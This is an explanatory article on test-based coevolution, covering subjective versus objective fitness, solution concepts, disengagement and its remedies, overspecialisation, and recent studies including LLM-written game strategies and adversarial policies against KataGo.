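# Subjective and objective fitness in test-based coevolution

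## Scoring against opponents and the two meanings of fitness

Test-based coevolution is a family of search methods in which a program improves a set of candidate solutions by scoring them against tests that change along with them. The candidates may be game players, robot controllers or sorting procedures, and the tests may be rival players, difficult inputs or problems to solve. Because the tests keep changing, a candidate's score depends on which ones it meets, and researchers call this score its subjective fitness. Objective fitness is the quality the designer wants, measured by a standard that stays the same whatever else is in the population. The search acts only on subjective fitness, so the designer needs the two to rise together, which they often fail to do.

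An ordinary evolutionary algorithm avoids this problem because it uses a fixed measure of quality, the fitness function. The program starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. It scores each candidate with the fitness function, discards the low scorers, and replaces them with altered copies of the survivors. Some alterations are small random changes (mutation), and others splice parts of two survivors together (recombination). The program then scores the new population and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of generations. It needs no insight into the problem it is solving. The fitness function just has to give better candidates higher scores often enough for selection to favor them.

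Coevolution keeps this loop and changes where the score comes from. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, describe the basic competitive arrangement: two populations evolve side by side, one of candidates and one of tests, and in each generation the program pairs members of one with members of the other. A candidate earns fitness by passing tests, and a test earns fitness by showing that a candidate is wrong. In games the two roles often merge, since each player serves as a test for the others. (There is also a cooperative branch of the field, where a candidate is one part of a team and its score depends on its teammates. That branch has its own difficulties.)

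### Hillis's sorting networks

Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, credits an experiment by Hillis with drawing attention to coevolution in the early 1990s. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, set out to evolve sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the items at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to find a list that sorts any input in as few steps as possible.

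In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a 65-step network for sorting 16 items and conjectured that nobody could do better. Two years later others found one with 63 steps. Shapiro got to 62 in 1969, and later that year Green got to 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

Hillis first tried ordinary evolution, with a population of 65,536 networks that each had between 60 and 120 steps. To give them a head start, he fixed the first 32 steps to a pattern that most of the best known networks share. Each network's score was the fraction of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly. The higher-scoring half bred for up to 5,000 generations, with mates chosen from nearby positions on a two-dimensional grid. The best network needed 65 steps, the same number as the best network known in 1962.

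Hillis saw two problems. The population settled early on a reasonable network and got stuck at a local optimum, where it could not improve without temporarily getting worse. Testing was also wasteful. After the first few generations, almost every viable network sorted almost every test input, so most tests did not help distinguish better networks from worse ones.

So he let the inputs evolve too, and called them parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test inputs at one location on the grid, and its score was the number of those inputs that the network at the same location failed to sort. The network's score was the number it sorted correctly. If a flaw became common among the networks, parasites that exposed it scored well and multiplied, so networks with that flaw soon scored poorly. With parasites, the best network needed 61 steps, four fewer than without them and one more than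 Green's.

This also saved a lot of computation. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any sequence, so 2^16 = 65,536 inputs are enough to check whether a 16-item network works. Testing each of the 65,536 networks on all of these inputs would take about 4.3 billion sorts per generation, while testing each on 10 to 20 inputs takes about a million.

This well-known comparison was not tightly controlled. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, points out that the settings differed between the two conditions, since the coevolutionary version also used position on the grid to decide which individuals met. The runs with parasites also lasted longer, in some cases for tens of thousands of generations, although Hillis reports that runs with a fixed criterion tended to get stuck after a few hundred. He describes the parasite runs as consistently better and faster, but he gives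 figures only for the best network from each condition, with no spread across runs. Evolving the tests probably did help, but it is hard to say how much of the gap between 65 and 61 it accounts for.

Unlike most users of coevolution, Hillis could judge his networks by counting steps rather than by their scores against the parasites. Those scores would have been a poor guide, since a network that sorts 18 of 20 hard inputs may well be better than one that sorts 20 of 20 easy ones. Miconi notes that Hillis chose coevolution for efficiency, even though a hand-written fitness function was available.

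Other problems may have no objective measure of fitness. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter, presents coevolutionary algorithms as methods for problems with no known function for evaluating solutions, so selection has to use the combined outcomes of interactions. Games are the standard example. Simione and Nolfi (2019) call competitive coevolution a natural choice for games because an absolute measure of quality is hard or impossible to find. Cartlidge adds that writing an adequate fitness function can be as hard as solving the problem itself. Coevolution removes the need for such a function, but without one, researchers lose the easiest way to check whether the search is making progress.

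### The two definitions

Richter (2018), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, distinguishes the two kinds of fitness precisely. Fitness is objective if the candidate alone determines it, so identical candidates have the same fitness regardless of the rest of the population. f_obj(x) denotes the objective fitness of candidate x.

Subjective fitness needs opponents. The program draws a sample of m of them, call them s₁ to sₘ, plays x against each, and takes the mean outcome:

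f_sub(x) = (1/m) × [outcome(x, s₁) + outcome(x, s₂) + … + outcome(x, sₘ)]

If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, f_sub is the share of contests that x wins. The word "subjective" is a little misleading, because the score accurately records x's results against those particular opponents and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Suppose each candidate is a number, where higher is better and the higher number wins every contest. Candidates worth 50 and 60 both beat opponents worth 40, 42 and 45, so f_sub is 1 for both, and selection based on f_sub doesn't favor the 60. Against opponents worth 40, 55 and 58, the 60 still wins all three contests, but the 50 wins only one, so its f_sub drops to 1/3 even though neither candidate has changed.

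The scores can even reverse the order of two candidates. In Richter's set-up the program draws a fresh sample for every candidate, so the 50 might meet 40, 42 and 45 while the 60 meets 55, 61 and 70. The 50 then scores 1 and the 60 scores a third. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that two members of a population may not be properly comparable if they faced different opponents, and that any ranking built on such scores is a noisy estimate. Larger samples make a reversal less likely, but the improvement is slow. If each candidate meets 15 opponents drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, a 60 wins about 59% of its contests on average and a 50 wins about 50%, but the 50 still scores higher a little under a quarter of the time.

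Designers can trade accuracy against the number of contests in several ways. With N candidates and N tests, giving each candidate a single contest takes N contests, while playing every candidate against every test takes N². A popular compromise, which Miconi traces to Karl Sims's work on evolving virtual creatures, is to play every candidate against the other side's latest champion. This is fair because all candidates face the same opponent, but the scores reflect performance against only that opponent.

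The two kinds of fitness converge under some conditions. For the number contest, Richter's requirements are roughly that the sample of opponents is large and that it is spread evenly over the whole range of objective fitness. An evolving population is unlikely to meet the second requirement for long, because selection multiplies the winners and the population clusters. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) treats subjective fitness as the algorithm's view of the problem that objective fitness poses, and reports that it usually overestimates or underestimates objective fitness by an amount that changes as the populations evolve.

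### What counts as a solution

The problem itself defines objective fitness for numbers and sorting networks, but not for chess players. Richter remarks that objective fitness can be obtained, at least in principle, by combining all possible interactions. But even with a complete table of results, someone still has to decide how to combine the entries into a ranking.

Comparing two candidates takes a common set of opponents and a criterion for combining the results, because the winner of a match between the two isn't necessarily the better player. In Miconi's example, A beats every opponent except Z, and Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, but hardly anyone would want an algorithm that preferred Z.

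Ficici, whose work Miconi draws on heavily, called such a rule a solution concept. It divides the candidates into those that count as solutions and those that don't. O'Reilly and colleagues list four common ones: maximum expected utility (the best average result), best worst case, Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality. These can select different candidates even in a small example. Here four candidates face two tests, and each entry is the candidate's score.

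| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

A wins on **best average result**, the conventional criterion and the one Miconi thinks is closest to what most researchers mean by performance. The winner depends on how often each test comes up. If test 2 were twice as common as test 1, A's average would fall to 4 and D would win with 6.

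**Best worst case** picks B, which never scores below 4. That makes sense if an adversary chooses the test, but otherwise it looks overcautious, since B has the lowest average in the table.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a state in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice while the other side's choice stays the same. If the tests gain whatever the candidates lose, the candidates' equilibrium is a mixture that plays A 40% of the time and D 60% of the time. It earns 5.2 on average against either test, which is better than B's guaranteed 4 if the user cares about the average over many contests. The tests' equilibrium is also a mixture, in which 7 of every 15 contests use test 1. Miconi finds the concept awkward in practice, because an equilibrium is only sure to exist if mixtures are allowed, and a designer who wanted one good candidate ends up with several candidates and a probability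 of playing each.

**Pareto optimality** eliminates a candidate only if another does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. A does better than C on both tests, so C is eliminated. A, B and D remain, even though B's average is lower than C's. The rule is hard to argue with, but it often eliminates few candidates. Miconi reports that in some of Ficici and Pollack's experiments, more than 75% of the candidates explored remained.

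So a phrase like "true quality" is incomplete until someone names the solution concept. In the table, a search that converged on B would succeed or fail depending on which solution concept the designer had in mind. Ficici remarked that this may seem obvious but that "years of coevolutionary practice indicate otherwise".

### Local, historical and global progress

Once there is a criterion, the choice of opponents still matters, and Miconi thinks much of the confusion about progress in coevolution comes from leaving that choice unstated. He distinguishes three things that people call progress, each of which compares new candidates with their ancestors against a different set of opponents. Local progress means doing better against the current opponents, historical progress means doing better against all the opponents the search has met so far, and global progress means doing better against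 every possible opponent. Whether a new candidate would beat an old one in a direct contest is a separate question.

The same replacement can be progress in one sense and decline in another. Suppose that C replaces D in the same table, with the average score as the criterion. If every current opponent is test 1, this is local progress, because the score rises from 2 to 9. If the population also met test 2 some generations ago, it is a historical decline, because the average over both tests drops from 5 to 4.5. If test 2 has never appeared, the replacement is historical progress too, because C does better on everything seen so far, but it is still a global decline.

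Selection directly produces only local progress. Designers can encourage historical progress by keeping an archive of earlier opponents and testing new candidates against them. No comparable method exists for global progress, because it would require testing against opponents that nobody has found yet. Miconi criticizes early work in the field for assuming that each kind of progress would lead to the next.

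For some solution concepts, historical progress does imply global progress. Ficici called a solution concept monotonic if a new champion that is better against the opponents met so far is guaranteed to be better against all possible opponents. He proved that Nash equilibrium is monotonic, and that Pareto optimality is too under certain conditions. The best average result, which is the concept most people want, is not monotonic. A search that uses it can keep complete records and still replace a candidate with a worse one, as happened when C replaced D. Even for the monotonic concepts, the guarantee takes a lot of memory and computation, because the search must never discard information and must keep comparing candidates against every opponent it has ever met. Miconi suspects that most practitioners will go on using the average.

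### The Red Queen

Even local progress is hard to see in a plot of scores. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that a group of organisms is about as likely to die out after a long existence as after a short one. He suggested that species gain no lasting safety from adapting because their competitors, predators and prey adapt as well. The idea is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay where she is.

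In coevolution, the Red Queen effect makes the ordinary graph of fitness over time nearly useless, because relative scores can stay flat while the populations steadily improve, steadily decline or do neither. Suppose again that the candidates are numbers, and that each population covers a narrow range of values. If both populations climb together from around 20 to around 80, a typical candidate wins about half its contests throughout. The same is true if both fall from 80 to 20, or if neither changes.

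A rising score is also weak evidence of improvement, because the opponents may have become worse. A candidate whose objective fitness stays at 50 goes from losing every contest to winning every contest if its opponents' objective fitness drops from the 60s to the 40s.

People hoped for an arms race, in which mutual adaptation adds up to lasting improvement. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who developed the idea in biology, saw that predators might catch no more prey than before and still be far better hunters than their ancestors. They suggested that Eocene predators chasing modern prey might be like a Spitfire chasing a jet. But they did not think such improvement was inevitable. Simione and Nolfi quote their list of other possible outcomes: one side drives the other to extinction, one side reaches an optimum and keeps the other from reaching its own, both settle at a local optimum, or the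 two cycle endlessly. Simione and Nolfi add that even long-lasting progress against competitors does not necessarily mean global progress.

### A test bed with known answers

To find out which of these is happening, it helps to study a problem where the experimenter can see both kinds of fitness at once. Real games and robots are poorly suited to this because they take a lot of setting up and their objective fitness is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to calculate. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001), Watson and Pollack proposed three much simpler "number games", meant to separate a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external metric and to show how coevolution can fail.

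The common set-up, described in Noble's lecture slides *Co-evolutionary Design II*, has two populations of 25 individuals. In the basic game, each individual stands for a whole number from 0 to 100. To score an individual, the program draws 15 members of the other population and compares its number with each of theirs. The higher number wins. The goal in both populations is to reach the highest numbers possible, but selection uses only the wins and losses. The experimenter also sees the numbers themselves, which are the objective fitness, written f_obj(x) = x in Richter's notation. The other versions replace the single number with several and change which of them decides a contest.

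Because the objective fitness is true by construction, an experimenter can plot it next to the subjective fitness for every generation and see when they diverge. They can differ by as much as the scale allows. For example, the scoring rule that Richter gives counts a tie as 0, so if every member of both populations reached an objective fitness of 100, they would all have a subjective fitness of 0.

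## Loss of gradient when opponents no longer tell candidates apart

If every member of a population gets the same score, selection cannot favor any of them. This does little harm once they have all reached 100, but it can happen at any level, and then improvement stops. Researchers call this loss of gradient, or disengagement.

The loss of gradient usually starts because one side has the easier job. Cartlidge gives the example of pursuers and evaders, where escaping is often much easier at first than catching. Sorting is probably similar, since a hard list is easier to find than a good sorting network. A model trained to write difficult problems for another model may also end up writing problems that the second model never solves.

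Suppose that three candidates with values 42, 46 and 50 each play four tests with values 44, 48, 55 and 60. The candidates win zero, one and two contests, so selection correctly favors the 50. Only the 44 and the 48 tell the candidates apart, because the other two tests beat everyone. But tests earn fitness by winning, so the 44 and the 48 have the lowest scores on their side and leave the fewest copies. Once selection has removed them, every candidate scores 0 and every test scores 1.

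Once opponents no longer tell candidates apart, the program in effect picks parents at random in both populations, and harmful mutations accumulate because selection no longer removes them. This is called drift. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that drift is likely to make near-optimal populations worse, since most random changes to a good candidate are harmful.

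Candidates can also become too good for the tests to distinguish them. Cartlidge compares this to school exams. In 2003, 38.9% of A-level mathematics students in England and Wales got the top grade, and universities found it increasingly hard to tell the best applicants apart. Equal scores can be a sign of success, as when every network sorts every possible input correctly. But the inputs then drift and will probably get easier, so networks that develop new flaws may not score any lower.

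### One opponent or fifteen

Noble describes the basic number game from *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, in which both populations climbed to the maximum when each individual was scored against 15 opponents but repeatedly disengaged when each was scored against only one.

A single contest says very little. Suppose that one candidate wins 60% of its contests on average and another wins 50%, and that each plays one independently drawn opponent. The better candidate scores higher only if it wins and the other loses, which happens 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. The worse one scores higher 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. Larger samples change the odds like this:

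| Opponents per candidate | Better one scores higher | Worse one scores higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| 15 | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| 100 | 91% | 7% | 2% |

Going from one opponent to five makes a wrong ranking slightly more likely, because the extra opponents break many ties, some of them the wrong way. Beyond five opponents, wrong rankings become rarer, but halving the random error in an average takes four times as many contests.

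Giving both candidates the same opponents makes them easier to compare. In the number game, a 60 beats every opponent that a 50 beats, so the 50 can never score higher against shared opponents. If a tenth of the opponents fall between the two, one shared opponent has a 10% chance of telling them apart, and 15 have a 79% chance.

Small samples also make disengagement more likely. Suppose the tests are so far ahead that only one of the 25 still loses to the best candidate. With a single random opponent, that candidate has a 4% chance of meeting that test and showing its advantage. With 15 independent draws, the chance is 46%. Cartlidge calls disengagement "contingent" if other draws from the current population would have separated the candidates, and "full" if no draw would. Larger samples help only with contingent disengagement. In his experiments, disengagement became rarer as samples and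 populations grew, but it never disappeared.

### Where drift leads

Many versions of the number game represent each number as the count of ones in a 100-bit string. In a common version, mutation redraws each bit with a small probability m, and a redrawn bit becomes a 1 with probability β. Without selection, a string with n ones changes by an average of m × (100β − n) ones per generation, so it tends to move toward 100β from either side. Cartlidge mostly used β = 0.5 and m = 0.03 for his candidates. With these settings, a drifting population that starts at 90 ones loses about 1.2 ones in the first generation and half of its lead over 50 within about 23 generations.

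Giving each population a different β makes one side's job easier. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) shows one run in which β was 0.5 for both sides and both reached 100 ones. In another run, β was 0.25 for the candidates and 0.75 for the tests. Both sides reached about 50 ones by generation 150, but after that every test had more ones than every candidate. The tests drifted up to 75 ones and the candidates down to 25. These drift levels were so far apart that the two populations had no realistic chance of having similar numbers of ones again.

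The winning side can get worse too. In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock gave each test two strings and counted a position if either string had a 1 there. This put the drift level at 75 for the tests and 50 for the candidates. In a typical run, both sides improved quickly, disengaged at around generation 75, and then declined to those levels. They stayed disengaged until about generation 450, and the tests had perfect subjective fitness throughout that time.

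Long periods of disengagement can wipe out the advantage of evolving the tests. Cartlidge also ran the game with fresh random tests in every generation. Few of these tests were close enough to the candidates to tell any of them apart, but the candidates still hovered around 60 ones. Candidates that stayed engaged with evolving tests had about 30 more, while disengaged candidates drifted at around 50.

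### Rewarding tests that sometimes lose

One family of remedies changes what the tests are rewarded for. Rosin's "phantom parasite" slightly lowers the score of any test that beats all its opponents. Ficici and Pollack went further and selected tests directly for how well they separate candidates. Cartlidge and Bullock's method, reduced virulence, takes its idea from biology, where a parasite that disables its host too quickly may have less chance to spread. The fitness of a test becomes

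f = 2x/v − x²/v²

Here v is a setting between 0.5 and 1 called the virulence. In Cartlidge's version, x is the test's score divided by the highest score of any test in that generation, so the best test always has x = 1. The formula equals 1 − (1 − x/v)², so fitness peaks at x = v.

At v = 1, more wins always mean more fitness, as in ordinary coevolution. If each test plays five contests and the best test wins all five, its fitness at v = 0.75 is 0.89. A test that wins four gets 0.996 and one that wins three gets 0.96, both higher than the unbeaten test. At v = 0.5, the unbeaten test gets 0, the same as a test that never wins.

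This worked well in the number game. When Cartlidge gave the tests a β of 0.9, ordinary coevolution typically disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered, while runs with v = 0.75 from the start stayed engaged. The phantom parasite did better than no remedy, but it did worse than v = 0.75 or v = 0.5 when the tests' advantage was large.

Reduced virulence prevents disengagement but doesn't reverse it. If every test wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and the formula gives them all the same fitness. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting populations far apart, with 30 runs at each of three virulence levels. Virulence didn't affect how long the populations took to meet, which depended only on chance. Once they meet, the first test to lose a contest has more offspring than the others if virulence is low, which draws the populations together. At v = 1 that test has fewer, and the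 populations tend to separate again at once.

The evidence from a harder problem is weaker. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved 45-step networks for sorting 13 items, with 30 runs per condition, and checked the networks on all possible inputs. Reduced virulence clearly helped with populations of 25, and it helped less with populations of 50 and 100. That fits the explanation, because small populations are more likely to disengage. But the experiment didn't show that disengagement had held back the ordinary runs, and Cartlidge and Bullock call the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

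Lowering virulence can also reduce how many ones a population reaches. Cartlidge had a single population play against itself, which kept it engaged whatever the virulence, and measured the average number of ones after 600 generations. It was 99.1 at v = 1, 94.8 at v = 0.75 and 75.1 at v = 0.5. So the designer wants the highest virulence that keeps the populations engaged. That value depends on how lopsided the contest is, which is hard to know in advance and can change during a run.

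### Automatic adjustment

Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud, in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*, let the program tune v as it runs. In each generation it adds a step Δ to v:

Δ(now) = μ × Δ(previous) + α × (1 − μ) × (τ − average score)

The average is the population's normalized mean score, and τ is the target for it. Virulence falls when the population scores above the target and rises when it scores below. The constant α sets the speed of adjustment, and μ carries over part of the previous step to smooth the changes. The recommended values are α = 0.0125, μ = 0.3 and τ = 0.56. These make the adjustment gradual. If the average stayed at 0.9, v would take about 120 generations to fall from 1 to 0.5. A faster rule therefore applies in the first few generations, when very unevenly matched populations could disengage almost immediately.

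The method moves the guesswork from v to three constants. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that those values worked in several quite different problems, including sorting networks and maze navigation, but they wanted a method with nothing to calibrate. Theirs, substitution of the fittest, starts from the gap between the average scores of the two populations:

δ = |average score of A − average score of B|

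If δ is larger than in the previous generation, the program intervenes as follows:

1. It computes κ = n × δ^(1/δ), rounded up, where n is the population size. For n = 25, a gap of 0.5 gives κ = 7, while gaps below 0.3 give almost no substitutions.
2. In the losing population, the κ best individuals replace the κ worst. The program then adds δ to everyone's score, up to a maximum of 1.
3. In the winning population, the κ worst replace the κ best. The program then subtracts δ from everyone's score, down to a minimum of 0.
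4. Selection and mutation go on as usual with the altered scores.

So the losing side speeds up and the winning side slows down, but this requires deliberately discarding the winning side's best members. If κ is more than half the population, the two groups overlap and only n − κ individuals change. At δ = 1 nobody changes, so this method can't re-engage fully disengaged populations either. It also relies on δ to detect disengagement, but if every individual on both sides won exactly half its contests, δ would be 0 even though selection would have no fitness differences to act on.

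The comparison of the two automatic methods in the number game covered 50 combinations of mutation bias, most of which favored the tests, with 50 runs of 1,000 generations for each.

| Combinations of bias (out of 50) in which… | Virulence adaptation | Substitution of the fittest |
|---|---|---|
| all 50 runs stayed engaged | 12 | 38 |
| at least 40 runs stayed engaged | 42 | 49 |
| at least 40 runs produced a perfect candidate | 21 | 20 |
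| all 50 runs produced a perfect candidate | 18 | 18 |

Substitution kept the populations engaged much better than virulence adaptation did, but it was no better at finding good candidates. When the bias was very unequal, candidates got closer to the maximum with virulence adaptation. Part of the difference in engagement matters less than it seems, because some populations under virulence adaptation disengaged only after they had found a perfect candidate. The constants for virulence adaptation had also been tuned for a narrower range of biases and shorter runs. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge tested substitution only in this simple game, and they worry that suddenly removing the leaders could itself cause disengagement in harder problems.

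### Comparing candidates with their own side

Another approach leaves the tests' goals alone and changes how the program compares individuals. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon began with a simple rule in which random individuals compete and the program replaces any that reaches N defeats. With two separate populations, this led to severe disengagement. One population found a somewhat effective strategy, the strategy spread, and soon every member of the other population was losing every contest.

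They noticed that Karl Sims's algorithm, which scores every individual against the other side's latest champion, didn't have this problem in similar experiments. One reason they gave was that Sims used continuous scores, so a narrow loss scored higher than a heavy one. The other was that individuals competed for survival only with members of their own population, based on how each did against the same opponent.

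So they redefined a defeat as doing worse than a peer against the same opponent. Two individuals from population A, A1 and A2, each play B1, and the one with the lower score takes a strike, even if both lost to B1. The next comparison reuses the result between A2 and B1. A new individual, B2, also plays A2, and whichever of B1 and B2 did worse against A2 takes a strike. Each comparison after the first therefore usually needs only one new contest.

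With a plain win or loss, two candidates that both lose to a shared opponent are tied, however different they are. Miconi and Channon argue that continuous scores are not enough if the program uses them only to decide which side won. The method therefore suits problems where the size of a defeat is meaningful. They used a contest in which two simulated creatures fight over a box and the score depends on how close each one ends up to it. In a game like chess, a designer would have to invent a measure of how badly a player lost, and a poor choice could easily reward the wrong thing.

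The new comparison removed disengagement, but its effect on the creatures' quality is less clear. Miconi and Channon ran matches between champions from their algorithm and from their version of Sims's, with 12 runs of each and 150,000 contests per run. At first, their own algorithm won by a wide margin. After they rebuilt Sims's algorithm to follow the original more closely, with much harsher selection, Sims's won. They then revised their own algorithm, which started out behind and eventually drew level. These changes to selection and reproduction seem to have mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

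### Which way the gradient points

All these remedies try to keep scores from becoming equal, but unequal scores are useful only if they favor candidates with higher objective fitness. Assigning scores at random would also keep them unequal, but selection based on those scores would be no better than drift.

The number game makes this look easier than it is, because when two candidates get different scores against the same opponents, the better one always scores higher. Few real problems have this property. A candidate can do well against one opponent because of a quirk of that opponent, and the gradient will then lead toward exploiting the quirk.

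Miconi and Channon saw this in the early version of Sims's algorithm, which had no trouble with disengagement. Both populations would evolve creatures that moved fairly well and could compete for the box. Some of these creatures had come to rely on sensors that tracked the opponent to control their movement, so an opponent could disrupt it by staying still or falling on its side. Creatures that did little else scored well against the current champion and replaced it. This upset the ranking in both populations, and evolution more or less had to start again. The problem became much rarer after Miconi and Channon removed some of the sensors and rebuilt the algorithm, but a creature could still become champion through a lucky move that would fail most of the time.

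## Overspecialisation against the opponents met in training

The simulated creatures that won by falling over had adapted to one weakness in one kind of opponent. This is overspecialisation, where candidates become better against the opponents they meet in training but worse against others as a result. Cartlidge illustrates it with tennis. If one population of players has slow reactions, the other can win by hitting the ball harder. Selection then favours power over many generations, while agility, accuracy and stamina decline, and the players struggle against a good all-rounder.

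An ability can decline because it competes with the favored one, as when extra muscle makes a player slower, or because no opponent tests it. Suppose a population can return drop shots, but its current opponents never play any. Selection then no longer maintains the return, so it drifts, and the players' scores won't reflect the loss until an opponent plays a drop shot again.

O'Reilly and colleagues use the term coevolutionary forgetting for the evolutionary loss of the ability to beat a particular opponent. Forgetting often accompanies overspecialisation, but a candidate can also be overspecialised because its ancestors never had the missing ability. The remedies differ because replaying old opponents can protect a skill the population once had but can't produce one that no opponent has ever required.

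### The second number game

Watson and Pollack's second number game, in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, produces overspecialisation with very little machinery. Each player now has ten numbers instead of one, and the goal is to be high on all ten. To decide a contest, the program finds the dimension on which the two players differ most, and the player with the higher number there wins. In other words, x beats y if

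max(xᵢ − yᵢ) > max(yᵢ − xᵢ)

where each maximum is taken over all the dimensions i. Noble reports that the populations specialized in a few dimensions at a time and that no true generalists evolved.

When the dimension with the largest difference decides the game, a player can beat an opponent with a higher total. The player (9, 2, 2) leads (5, 5, 5) by 4 on the first dimension and trails by 3 on each of the others, so it wins, although its total is 13 against 15. This can't happen with two dimensions, because the player with the larger lead also has the higher total. With ten dimensions, the winner's total can be much further behind. A player with one 10 and nine 3s has a total of 37, and it beats a player with ten 6s, whose total is 60.

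Under this rule, a specialist also gains little by improving on its weaker dimensions. If (9, 2, 2) became (9, 4, 4), its total would rise by 4, but it would still beat (5, 5, 5), as it did before. At most two dimensions matter in a contest: those with the player's largest lead and largest deficit. Small changes on the other eight usually don't affect the result.

Nor do specialists necessarily drive their opponents to become generalists. Once (9, 2, 2) is common, (6, 6, 6) beats it, but so does (2, 10, 2), which leads by 8 on the second dimension and trails by 7 on the first. Both get full marks, and selection has no reason to prefer the player with a total of 18 to the one with 14. (The rule even allows three players to beat one another in a circle, but none of these examples depends on that.)

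Noble suggests that a wider range of opponents would help, an idea he takes from Bullock, who drew on biology. A parasitic bird and its host may adapt to each other through a single pair of traits, such as the egg's resemblance to the host's own and the host's ability to spot it. Crustaceans, by contrast, evolved hard shells in response to many predators with different ways of breaking them. Bullock thought crustaceans were the better model for engineers, because adapting to a single opponent tends to produce brittle solutions.

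### A training set that moves

Cartlidge connects overspecialisation with overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits accidental features of its training data. Both produce good results in training and worse ones elsewhere. But ordinary overfitting involves a fixed data set, whereas in coevolution the training set changes in response to the candidates.

If tennis players train against a fixed set of opponents who all happen to be right-handed, they can exploit this bias for as long as training lasts. If the opponents evolve, left-handers will start to win more often and multiply, so the bias probably won't last. Cartlidge rightly counts this as an advantage of coevolution, but the players may then lose what they had learned about right-handers. If they do, evaluating them only against left-handers would show an improvement and miss their new weakness against right-handers.

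With fixed data, a designer can often reduce overfitting by collecting more examples from the same source. The nearest equivalent in coevolution, drawing more opponents from the current population, is less useful. It makes the scores less noisy, but if those opponents play alike, a hundred of them test much the same skills as ten. The designer needs different kinds of opponents, and the population may not contain any.

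Chong, Tiňo and Yao define generalization in coevolutionary learning as a candidate's performance against many test opponents that it may never have met in training.

### Strategies written by language models

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) made this comparison directly. It evolved programs that play a simulated game of capture the flag with three boats on each side. Each program was a Python file of 500 to 1,700 lines. To mutate a program, a language model read it along with its results against each opponent, then wrote a complete new version. Every run started from four handwritten strategies and lasted 400 iterations.

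Their system, FAMOU, changed how the program scored candidates in three ways:

- Each new champion joined the pool of opponents, so later candidates had to play it too.
- The opponent that the champion found hardest got twice the weight. If five opponents each counted for 20% of the score, the hardest would now count for 40% and the others for 15% each.
- Promising candidates played 20 games against each opponent, rather than the three used for quick ranking. In preliminary tests the three-game scores had almost no correlation with the longer ones.

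Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two existing systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which kept their opponents fixed. They ran each system with two language models, three times per combination. The final test used five opponents from training and five that had played no part in it, with 20 games against each. These are the average win rates, with three of the "seen" figures worked out from the overall averages:

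| System | Language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.743 | 0.617 | 0.126 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.780 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.688 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.776 | 0.530 | 0.246 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.523 | 0.335 | 0.188 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.452 | 0.262 | 0.190 |

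With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve had the best results of any method against the opponents seen in training, but it lost about two thirds of its games against unseen opponents. Stronger opponents probably don't explain the drop, since Li and colleagues' rough strength ratings are lower on average for the unseen ones.

With Gemini, however, FAMOU had the best win rate against unseen opponents but also the largest drop. So its advantage there came from stronger play in general, and the evidence that it reduces overspecialisation comes from only one of the two language models.

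Three runs per combination is also very few. The difference of 0.275 between FAMOU and ShinkaEvolve on unseen opponents with DeepSeek is probably real, because it is large compared with the spread between runs (standard deviations of 0.072 and 0.054). ShinkaEvolve's lead of 0.037 on seen opponents could easily be noise, because FAMOU's results there had a standard deviation of 0.141. Both systems ran for the same number of iterations, but FAMOU used more computation because it played extra games.

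It is even harder to tell which change helped. Li and colleagues removed each one in turn, but they ran each variant only once and report the effect on a combined score over all ten opponents. That score fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without the champions in the pool, which was not a statistically significant difference, and to 0.385 without the longer evaluations. This suggests that less noisy scores may have mattered more than new opponents, but one run per variant is too few to be sure.

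The unseen opponents were also handwritten, and some used the same techniques as the seen ones, such as assigning roles by auction. A competition against other teams' entries was arguably a better test. In that competition, a strategy from FAMOU came first in the round-robin with real boats and third in simulation.

### KataGo

Even an extremely strong candidate can have a gap of this kind. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

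*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game toward a rare kind of position, involving a ring-shaped group of stones, that KataGo badly misjudges. People can easily learn to recognize such positions.

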